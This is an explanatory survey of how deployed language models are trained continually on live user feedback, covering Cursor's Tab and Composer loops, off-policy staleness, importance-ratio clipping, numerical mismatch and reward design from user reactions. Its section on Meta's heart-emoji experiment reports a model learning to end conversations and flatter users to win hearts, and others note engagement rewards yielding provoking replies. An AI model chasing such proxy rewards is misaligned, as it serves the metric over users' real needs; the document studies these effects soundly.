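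The drawback is that models learn much more slowly through weight updates than from text in their context. Cursor's code-completion model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all training one skill that every user shares. One person's week of work supplies far too little data to train a model this way. Patel suggests *self-distillation*, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's history as it does when it can see that history. This needs no separate reward and provides a training signal at every token. Patel imagines a user approving a week of work with a thumbs-up, after which the model would absorb what it learned into its weights. That would be a filtered deployment loop like the one in the planning experiment, except that a single human judgement would cover the whole week.

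*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues more generally that the best version of most deployed products will keep learning, provided the product still receives a usable measure of its performance. Most products operate in a world too complex for any model to master before release. That world also changes as the system's own actions alter users' behaviour, outside conditions shift, the owners revise their goals, and unforeseen situations arise. A checkers program that plays perfectly, by contrast, has no reason to keep learning. The paper's examples include the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its method of matching drivers to riders from live results and reported more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

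Matching drivers to riders is a far narrower task than a language model's, so an update has much less to damage. The general argument also shows that adapting is valuable, but not that the weights have to change. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from text in context could count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough.

Patel also sets out the opposing view. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a model with a large enough context window could keep those six months of experience in its context. Slow learning during training matters less than it seems, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Facts such as who approves a budget or how a team names its files are better stored in a memory file that the user can correct than in the shared weights.

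Skills are harder to write down. In Agashe and colleagues' experiment with the programming language Q, a 7B model solved almost nothing with only worked examples in its context, and far more after reinforcement learning. The difference may be smaller for frontier models, which learn from context far better.

Even when a model has to learn something by changing its weights, the update may not have to be immediate. The planning loop improved through separate releases, each retrained from the same original model. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise found that training data refreshed every 100 updates worked about as well as fully online data. Behdin and colleagues agree that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, but they object to waiting for people to decide when to retrain, because performance may decline in the meantime. The size of that decline depends on how fast users'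 needs change. A tool that suggests code for new software libraries may need frequent updates, while one that solves planning puzzles could probably wait months.

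## How is a production training loop run, and what keeps it stable?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a chatbot that Anthropic researchers retrained about once a week on fresh human feedback. Paid crowdworkers talked with the latest model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their earlier data, trained a new reward model on the mixture, used it to train a new policy, and gave that policy to the crowdworkers for the next round. Fresh comparisons mattered because a reward model trained on weak replies is unreliable at scoring strong ones. When the researchers held the amount of data constant, crowdworkers preferred the model whose data included the later rounds.

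Cursor later shortened the cycle from a week to hours and replaced the hired raters with customers doing their own work. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). Before the purchase, Cursor had described two live training loops, one for code completion and one for a coding agent.

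### From a keystroke to a new model

The first loop trains Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trains Tab with a policy-gradient method that rewards accepted suggestions and penalises rejected ones (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). After each update, the logged suggestions come from an outdated policy, so Cursor releases the new model to collect fresh ones. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 to 33 million arrived in that time, though not all produced a suggestion.

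Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement would then be almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the predecessor's suggestions, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

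The other loop trains Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands over many turns. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described one cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work, and Cursor's servers turn the records into rewards. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint.
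2. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the weights and applies it.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Data collection then starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reports that this training improved Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give baseline rates, margins of error or the number of cycles. If the first change is relative and, for example, 70% of edits stayed before, about 71.6% stayed afterwards. A company with many users can measure a difference that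 small, but outsiders can't check it from the published figures.

Composer trains on live feedback only in the last stage. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said the model first learns to reason and use tools in simulated sessions. People won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the text generation for Cursor's training, added that a failure in simulation wastes some computing time rather than a customer's time.

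Between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, the score on CursorBench, Cursor's private set of engineering tasks, rose from 44.2% to 61.3%. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes this increase to additional pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, so Composer's large benchmark gains provide little evidence about the live loop.

Later accounts put more weight on a slower use of customer data. In a talk covered in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described an outer loop in which the model's developers use ratings, comments and A/B tests to find what to improve, then write new tests and harder training tasks for the next model. Customer data also entered training directly. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model it built with SpaceX's AI unit trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including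 developers' interactions with agents. Neither that announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* mentions updates from live feedback.

### Whose work becomes training data

A live loop learns from a biased sample of programmers. Composer's live data came from people who used Auto, and anyone who found the model poor could switch to another. Frequent users also contribute more sessions than occasional ones, and common programming languages contribute more than rare ones. Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a loop that learns from one organisation's sessions could adapt a model to that organisation. When everyone shares the same model, however, training favours the needs of its heaviest and most loyal users.

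The length of the cycle also affects which tasks contribute to training. Most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so a five-hour cycle captures most responses. An agent that works in the background for four hours may finish after data collection for its checkpoint has ended. Cursor must then drop the session, use it in a later cycle when the policy has changed, or wait. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but more informative, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it looked for stable settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it to train on longer tasks. Some outcomes, such as a security flaw found six months after a user accepts the code, will arrive too late for any such cycle.

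Consent also affects which users the model learns from. Neither of Cursor's accounts of its loops discusses consent, but the product has included a privacy mode, and the company says it does not train on the code of users who turn it on. If firms with confidential code opt out more often than hobbyists, the model learns less about the kind of work those firms do. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the open-source training system RLinf, describes their own version of the Tab loop and proposes starting with users who have opted in to experiments.

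Private material in a session remains part of training even after the session is turned into a reward. The reward may be a single number, but a policy-gradient update changes the probability of the exact tokens that the model wrote. If the model copied a password from a customer's file into a suggestion and the customer accepted it, the update makes the model slightly more likely to write that password, and deleting the log afterwards does not undo this. One session has a tiny effect in a batch of billions of tokens, but a string that recurs in many sessions has a larger one.

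### One attempt at each situation

In a simulation, developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as GRPO requires. A live user sees one response, and what they do next changes the state of their project. Another user with a similar request has different code and standards, so the response to that user is not a second attempt at the same task.

RLinf's developers therefore could not use GRPO for their version of the Tab loop. They used a form of PPO without the extra network that predicts future reward, so the reward itself serves as the advantage. They modified an editor plug-in to record an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user edits something else or does nothing for ten seconds. They had too few users to train on, so they used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score each completion from 0 to 10. The average score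 of a 1.5B model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32B model from the same family without this training. This shows that training on one response per request can work, but because the scores came from a model, they do not show whether programmers would accept more of the completions.

Without a group of attempts to compare against, the updates are noisier. Suppose users accept 90% of suggestions in half of all situations and 10% in the other half, and acceptance earns a reward of 1. With a group of attempts at one situation, the loop could estimate that situation's acceptance rate, and the variance of rewards around that rate would be 0.09. With one attempt each, the simplest baseline is the overall average of 0.5, and the variance around it is 0.25. The loop would need roughly 2.8 times as many samples for an equally precise update, because a rejection could reflect either a bad suggestion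 or a hard situation. A network that predicts the acceptance rate from the context could remove part of the extra variance. Jackson and colleagues do not say what baseline Composer's loop uses, but report that its objective is noisy and needs large batches.

### Why long rollouts go stale

Composer's live loop keeps its data on-policy by collecting sessions with one checkpoint, then updating the weights and releasing the new checkpoint before collecting more. Jackson and colleagues prefer this because older data would make a noisy objective even harder to optimise and could reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. According to Cassano, this leaves the training GPUs idle for long periods.

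In simulated training, some rollouts take much longer than others. Slides for *AReaL*, a training system that Fu and colleagues (2025) built, show a batch in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, most of the hardware sits idle. For example, if 64 machines run one rollout each, and 63 finish in ten minutes while one takes two hours, the machines are busy for about 10% of the available time.

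The traditional way to use hardware more efficiently is to generate enough rollouts for several updates at once, but this makes each successive update more off-policy. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) defines *lag* as the number of updates between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. In its experiments with a 7B model on mathematics problems, training this way was stable with 32 updates per round but diverged with 64.

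The alternative is to generate and train at the same time. Some machines produce rollouts continuously while others update the weights whenever a batch is ready. A rollout that takes time $t_{\text{gen}}$ then starts up to $t_{\text{gen}}/t_{\text{train}}$ updates before training can use it, where $t_{\text{train}}$ is the time per update. Dzhulgakov said that one update of Composer 2 took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes per update, a two-hour rollout is twelve updates old when it finishes, compared with one for a ten-minute rollout. Long tasks therefore increase staleness, in addition to making credit harder to assign.

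Finished rollouts can become stale while they wait for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this waiting time from generation time, since a rollout that was generated quickly may still be old when it reaches the trainer. Its method rejects the stalest rollouts and adjusts how many it rejects based on how full the queue is. On mathematics problems, this gave better results than training on every rollout and kept most of the speed of continuous training.

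### How importance ratios explode

In principle, a correction can make old rollouts as good as new ones. Each rollout $y$ gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This *importance ratio* is a product over all $T$ tokens:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

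Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The weighted update, averaged over enough rollouts, equals the one that fresh data would give. But a product of many numbers close to 1 can be far from 1. If the new policy makes every token 1% more likely, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and if 1% less likely, about 0.00004.

Usually some tokens become more likely and others less, so the changes partly cancel. The damage is still severe, and the *effective sample size* is one way to measure it. For $N$ rollouts with weights $w_i$, it is

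$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Equal weights give an ESS of 1. If four rollouts have weights of 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ESS is 0.29, so the batch is worth little more than one rollout. The last column of the table assumes that each token's ratio varies randomly and independently by about 5%.

| Tokens in the rollout | Ratio if every token is 1% likelier | Ratio if every token is 1% less likely | ESS with random changes of 5% |
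|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.00004 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00000000001 |

At 10,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model, almost every rollout has a weight near zero and a very rare one outweighs all the others, so the exact correction is useless in practice.

Most methods therefore correct each token by its own ratio alone. This is slightly wrong, because the text before the token also came from an older policy, but it keeps the weights manageable. PPO and GRPO then clip the ratios that remain large. For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, they maximise

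$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\text{clip}$ moves $r$ to the nearest edge of the band if it lies outside. Take $\epsilon=0.2$, a common choice, and a token with an advantage of +1. Once its ratio reaches 1.3, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The smaller one is constant, so the token has no further influence on the weights. The policy has already moved far enough towards it. For an advantage of −1, the influence stops when the ratio falls below 0.8. But if a token with an advantage of −1 has a ratio of 3, the terms are −3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −3. Clipping does not limit this case, and the token pushes on the weights three times as hard as usual.

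*Truncation* replaces the ratio with $\min(c, r)$, so a token with a very large ratio still counts, but its weight is at most $c$. Piché and colleagues set $c$ to 5. Both methods add some bias to the update but reduce its noise. They work well when the two policies are close, but no choice of $\epsilon$ or $c$ can recover information about outputs that the old policy hardly ever produced.

When the data are old, clipping can exclude a token before the update begins. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.13 now. Its ratio is already 1.3, so ordinary clipping with a 20% limit would ignore it if its advantage is positive. *AReaL* uses a variant called decoupled PPO, which weights the token by 1.3 but measures the permitted change from a recent policy instead of the one that wrote the token. The token can then contribute until its probability has risen by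 another 20%.

A separate penalty often keeps the policy near a reference model, and it too can become unstable. Distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $-\log r$, where $r$ is now a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Many training programs estimate it with $(r-1)-\log r$, which has the same average and is less noisy when the policies are close. But if the reference makes a token 100 times as likely as the sampling policy does, this estimate is about 94, whereas $-\log r$ is about −4.6. Cursor therefore used $-\log r$ for Composer 2.

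### Generating and training at the same time

Piché and colleagues reduced staleness by changing the weights in the middle of a rollout. After every update, the machines that generate text pause briefly, load the new weights, and continue from the same token. Early tokens in a long answer may therefore come from a policy many updates old, but the latest ones come from the current policy. On 128 GPUs, this method reached a given reward about twice as fast as the alternating method with 32 updates per round. Its maximum lag was higher than in any of the alternating runs, but its effective sample size was similar to alternating runs with eight updates per round. The speed of the alternating method was partly an estimate, because the researchers simulated it within their own system and corrected for the different division of hardware.

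Fu and colleagues' system also interrupts rollouts to load new weights, and it stops accepting new requests when the data would become too stale. They report training up to 2.77 times as fast as systems that wait for each batch. After each interruption, the software must recompute its stored intermediate results for all the text so far. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by letting each machine finish its current small batch before loading new weights, so every rollout comes from a single policy. The method works with ordinary GRPO, but the experiments covered only small lags.

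Khatri and colleagues found that continuous training with updates made mid-rollout reached a higher performance ceiling than alternating generation and training, and reached it sooner. They attribute the difference to the smaller gap between the policy that generates the data and the policy being trained.

Composer 2 used the same approach across data centres in several parts of the world. Its weights are about a terabyte, which would be slow to send overseas every few minutes. Most updates change them only slightly, so Cursor sends compressed differences of a few gigabytes. Dzhulgakov said that the transfer usually takes less than a minute and that generation pauses for at most about 30 seconds. When customer demand was low, Cursor also borrowed GPUs that normally served customers. It saves copies of unfinished coding sessions, including the state of their files and programs, because restarting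 a long rollout after a hardware fault would repeat a lot of work. The text-generation and simulation services failed several times during the run without stopping training.

The run was stable enough that both Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts rose throughout training. This result bears on whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens existing abilities. Many of the small-model experiments instead found a trade-off between the two scores. Cursor's training differed from theirs in too many ways to identify the cause of the different results, including model size, the range of tasks, and never training on the same prompt twice.

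### When two copies of the same model disagree

Even a rollout with no lag can be off-policy. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute updates, and even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. This happens because computers round most numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The two programs group their calculations differently, and even a single program may change its grouping when the number of requests changes.

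*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures how much the generating and training programs differ in the probabilities they assign to the same tokens. The average difference was small, but in a typical batch the largest difference for a single token was a factor of up to about 2.7. In one mathematics answer, the generating program produced the word "that", whereas the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

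The researchers then built a generator whose numerical results match the training program's exactly, and compared it with a standard one. They used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so each batch came from the current model. With the standard generator, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved for 280 steps and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact generator, the model kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534, which shows that rounding differences alone had caused the collapse.

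In a 1.7B model, GRPO's clipping did not prevent reward from falling when the generator and the training program computed different token probabilities. Clipping acts on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and developers can get the old probability in two ways. If the training program recalculates it, the ratio starts at exactly 1 even when the generator used a different probability, so clipping can't detect the mismatch. In the run that used this method, training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. If developers use the probability the generator recorded, the ratio is correct, but the update still improves the training program's version of the model, which differs slightly from the one that writes the text. Reward in that run fell to about 0.4. It stayed near 0.93 when the generator matched the training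 program exactly.

A check on individual tokens helps explain the decline. An update should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With the standard generator, 17.3% of tokens in the first ten steps had their probability move in the wrong direction.

*FP8-RL* (2026) surveys several published remedies. One is to treat the mismatch like staleness and apply truncated importance ratios, or to discard tokens and whole rollouts on which the two programs differ too much. In the experiments above, a combination of such corrections closely tracked the exact generator. Another remedy is to make both programs perform every calculation in the same order, which removes the mismatch entirely. Dzhulgakov estimated that this can make a system two or three times slower, and he preferred to remove about 90% of the mismatch for a slowdown of a few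 percent.

More precise number formats also help. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) identifies BF16, a common 16-bit format, as the main source of the mismatch. Between 1 and 2, BF16 represents numbers in steps of about 0.008, while FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.001. Switching to FP16 almost eliminated the mismatch. Khatri and colleagues' finding that more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the performance ceiling fits this explanation. However, FP16 covers a much narrower range of values, and RLinf's developers chose BF16 because it gave them steadier updates early in training.

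The mismatch is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models such as Composer 2, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. In Dzhulgakov's example, each layer picks the eight highest-scoring experts out of 384. A difference in the fifth decimal place can swap the eighth expert for the ninth, and the update then changes an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. *Router replay* prevents this by recording which experts the generator used and making the trainer use the same ones. Cursor overrides the record when the trainer gives a recorded expert an implausibly low score, which reduced the largest mismatches further.

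Cursor also matched the number formats used by the generator and the trainer. To save computing power, Composer 2's expert layers used 4-bit numbers when generating text, and the trainer used the same format to calculate probabilities. The trainer used more precise 8-bit numbers to work out the update, which the generator does not do. A fast, approximate form of division in the 4-bit conversion made training diverge after about a hundred steps.

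A deployed product needs more than stable training, because customers use the version of the model that the generating program runs. An improvement that exists only in the training program's version does not help them. Importance ratios can stabilise training without closing the gap between the two versions, whereas matching the two programs' calculations or using more precise numbers reduces the gap at its source.

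### Batches rather than a continuous stream

At a 2026 conference, Ronak Malde, the founder of Trajectory, which builds such loops for other firms, called current practice "pseudo-continual learning" (AI Engineer, *Scaling up Continual Learning*, 2026). Data arrive continuously from the product, but developers still train on them in offline batches and then upload the new model. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a fast version of this procedure, with a pause for testing in each round.

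Malde said that a complete solution is still far away. A product may have 10,000 rollouts in progress at once, all started at different times, and the trainer must combine them before too many are out of date. Because each live situation occurs only once, Trajectory uses self-distillation to learn from a single attempt.

Developers also regularly revise an agent's instructions and tools, which changes the situations the model encounters. Training on a session recorded before a search tool changed may teach the model to use the tool in a way that no longer works. An importance ratio can't correct for this because it compares two policies on the assumption that the tools respond the same way to both.

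## How can a user's behaviour be turned into a reward?

Most users never rate an answer. They accept it, edit it, complain about it or leave, and a company that wants to train on these reactions has to turn each one into a number. The same reaction can have several causes, and the people who react are rarely typical of all users.

### What each reaction measures

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
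|---|---|---|
| Rating or emoji | An opinion that the user chose to give | The great majority, who give none |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | A judgement made within seconds | Faults that the user discovers later |
| Edit that survives | Whether the code was still there some time later | Bad code that no one reviewed; good code deleted after a change of plan |
| Follow-up message | Often the reason for a complaint, in words | Users who gave up without replying |
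| Silence | Only that the user did nothing | Whether the user was satisfied, annoyed or interrupted |

Ratings depend heavily on who chooses to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About three quarters of the ratings in October and November 2024 were positive. The paper cautions that raters are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones.

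The share of positive ratings can therefore be far from the share of satisfied users. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 5% of dissatisfied users. Only 64% of the ratings will then be positive. A company that roughly knows these response rates can correct the average. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tested such a correction on simulated feedback and recovered the true average quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points. But training requires knowing which unrated answers were good, and a corrected average does not show this.

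Acceptance covers far more people, because everyone who sees a code suggestion either takes it or doesn't. But users often decide before they have run the code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that users keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

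Follow-up messages carry more information but are harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations, and its subtitle describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". Users in the first collection were comparing anonymous models, while those in the second were using GPT models for everyday tasks, with free access in exchange for sharing their logs. So "try again" could be a test of the model in the first collection and a complaint in the second.

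A company could reward the model for getting a reply, without interpreting what the reply says. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that signals favouring replies and longer conversations tended to make more of the model's messages controversial or unfriendly. Rewarding any reply produced the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because people answer when provoked. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

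### The price of a suggestion

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, has to decide when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified example, in which they want Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

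$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab does better not to show the second. The same method works for any threshold $t$, because rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection give an expected reward of $p-t$.

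The threshold is the minimum chance of acceptance a suggestion needs to be shown, so the average acceptance rate will be higher. If the chances of acceptance were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that showed every suggestion with a chance above 25% would have an average acceptance rate of 62.5%.

A separate filter could make the same decision. Jackson and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot used one in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab to make the decision, because Tab already has a detailed representation of the code. But a policy gradient can only learn from suggestions that users see, so Tab must sometimes show a suggestion even when withholding it would probably be better.

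The simplified reward also ignores the size of a suggestion. Suppose a ten-line edit has an 80% chance of acceptance, so it earns 0.55 on average. If Tab split it into five pieces with a 95% chance each, the pieces would earn 3.5 in total. The model would learn to offer code in small pieces, much like the short suggestions that worried GitHub. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the suggestion's size and for whether Tab could jump to other parts of the code to suggest more, but the company has not published the formula.

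### A baseline without a group

A live user normally sees only one response, so GRPO has no other responses to compare it with. The group's average reward is then that response's own reward, so its advantage is always zero, however the user reacts.

The overall average reward can serve as the baseline instead, but it makes for noisy updates because it treats easy and hard requests alike.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the group with a running record of how often the model has succeeded on each prompt. For a prompt $x$, the record holds a success count $\alpha$ and a failure count $\beta$, and the baseline is

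$$\hat v(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With a success count of 6 and a failure count of 2, the baseline is 0.75, so a success has an advantage of 0.25 and a failure −0.75. After each attempt, the software shrinks both counts and adds the new result. If it shrinks them by 10% and the attempt failed, they become 5.4 and 2.8, and the baseline falls to 0.66. The software shrinks the counts more when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at that prompt. It must calculate each advantage before it adds the new result, because a baseline that depends on the response being scored would bias the update.

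On five difficult mathematics benchmarks, an 8B Qwen3 model trained this way beat one trained with GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points, using a majority vote over 32 answers from each model. The method also doesn't have to wait for the slowest member of a group, which made training more than four times as fast in a simulation of agent tasks with very uneven running times.

A product rarely receives exactly the same request twice, unlike Xu and Ding's training setup, where prompts recur, so a company could instead keep a record for each kind of request or use a predictor like Copilot's old filter. It could also train a model to predict users' reactions and use it to score several responses to one prompt. This recreates a group of scored responses without showing every response to a user. Meta has tested a version of this approach on a large scale.

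### Meta's experiment with heart emojis

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "Love Reactions", the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with people continuing to use the chatbot. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up. This does not show that hearts measure usefulness, since people who enjoy chatting may send more hearts and come back more often.

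The researchers trained an 8B reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% and counted every message without one as a negative example, though most of those users had probably just not bothered to react.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, but hearts come from separate conversations. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses and kept only one from each pair. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on the full pairs.

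Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. None of those versions was trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation might be weaker for one that was.

Han and colleagues then trained versions of a 70B Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the best. Separate rewards covered helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and the versions differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. In the table, helpfulness is the average score from another reward model, and safety violations are the share of unsafe responses on a test set.

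| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

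The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate answers, so it could do little to improve accuracy. It also tended to score justified refusals low, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering out such examples barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

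Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often send a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model therefore learned to end conversations. In one example, the version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

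### Learning from the next message

A heart gives one score to a whole answer, but a reply can explain which part was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply for self-distillation. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model receives the conversation so far, $x$, and writes an answer, $y$.
2. The user replies with a message, $o$.
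3. The software adds $o$ to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
4. Given the longer prompt, the same model calculates the probability of each token in its original answer. It does not write a new one.
5. Training makes tokens more likely if the reply raised their probability and less likely if the reply lowered it.

Let $p_i$ be the original probability of token $i$, and $q_i$ its probability once the model can see the reply. The token's advantage is the logarithm of their ratio:

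$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma's probability was 0.6 originally and 0.06 with the reply in the model's context. Its advantage is then −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.8 to 0.9, its advantage is +0.12. The update discourages the model from continuing after "YES" without discouraging the correct answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against both.

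The full method compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model did not write. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\;\Big\|\;\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's ordinary predictions are from those it makes when given the reply. The bar means that training treats the predictions made with the reply as a fixed target. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used $A_i$ for only the tokens in the answer, which gives the same update on average.

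The method largely ignores irrelevant replies. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. They assume that the model treats the user's reply as evidence about the answer, as in Bayes' rule. But a complaint about length is evidence that the answer was long, so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable. The method seems to work because the prompt includes an instruction to use the reply as guidance. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory is.

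They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat logs that favours conversations containing feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy, and the token probabilities needed to correct for this were not available. The table shows results for the 8B Qwen3 model, including a run on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

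| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and those from random conversations are small enough that some may be due to chance. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, so a company would probably have to discard most of its logs to do better than it would with random conversations. The 4B Qwen3 model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code.

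Ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT models' answers cut the 4B model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers.

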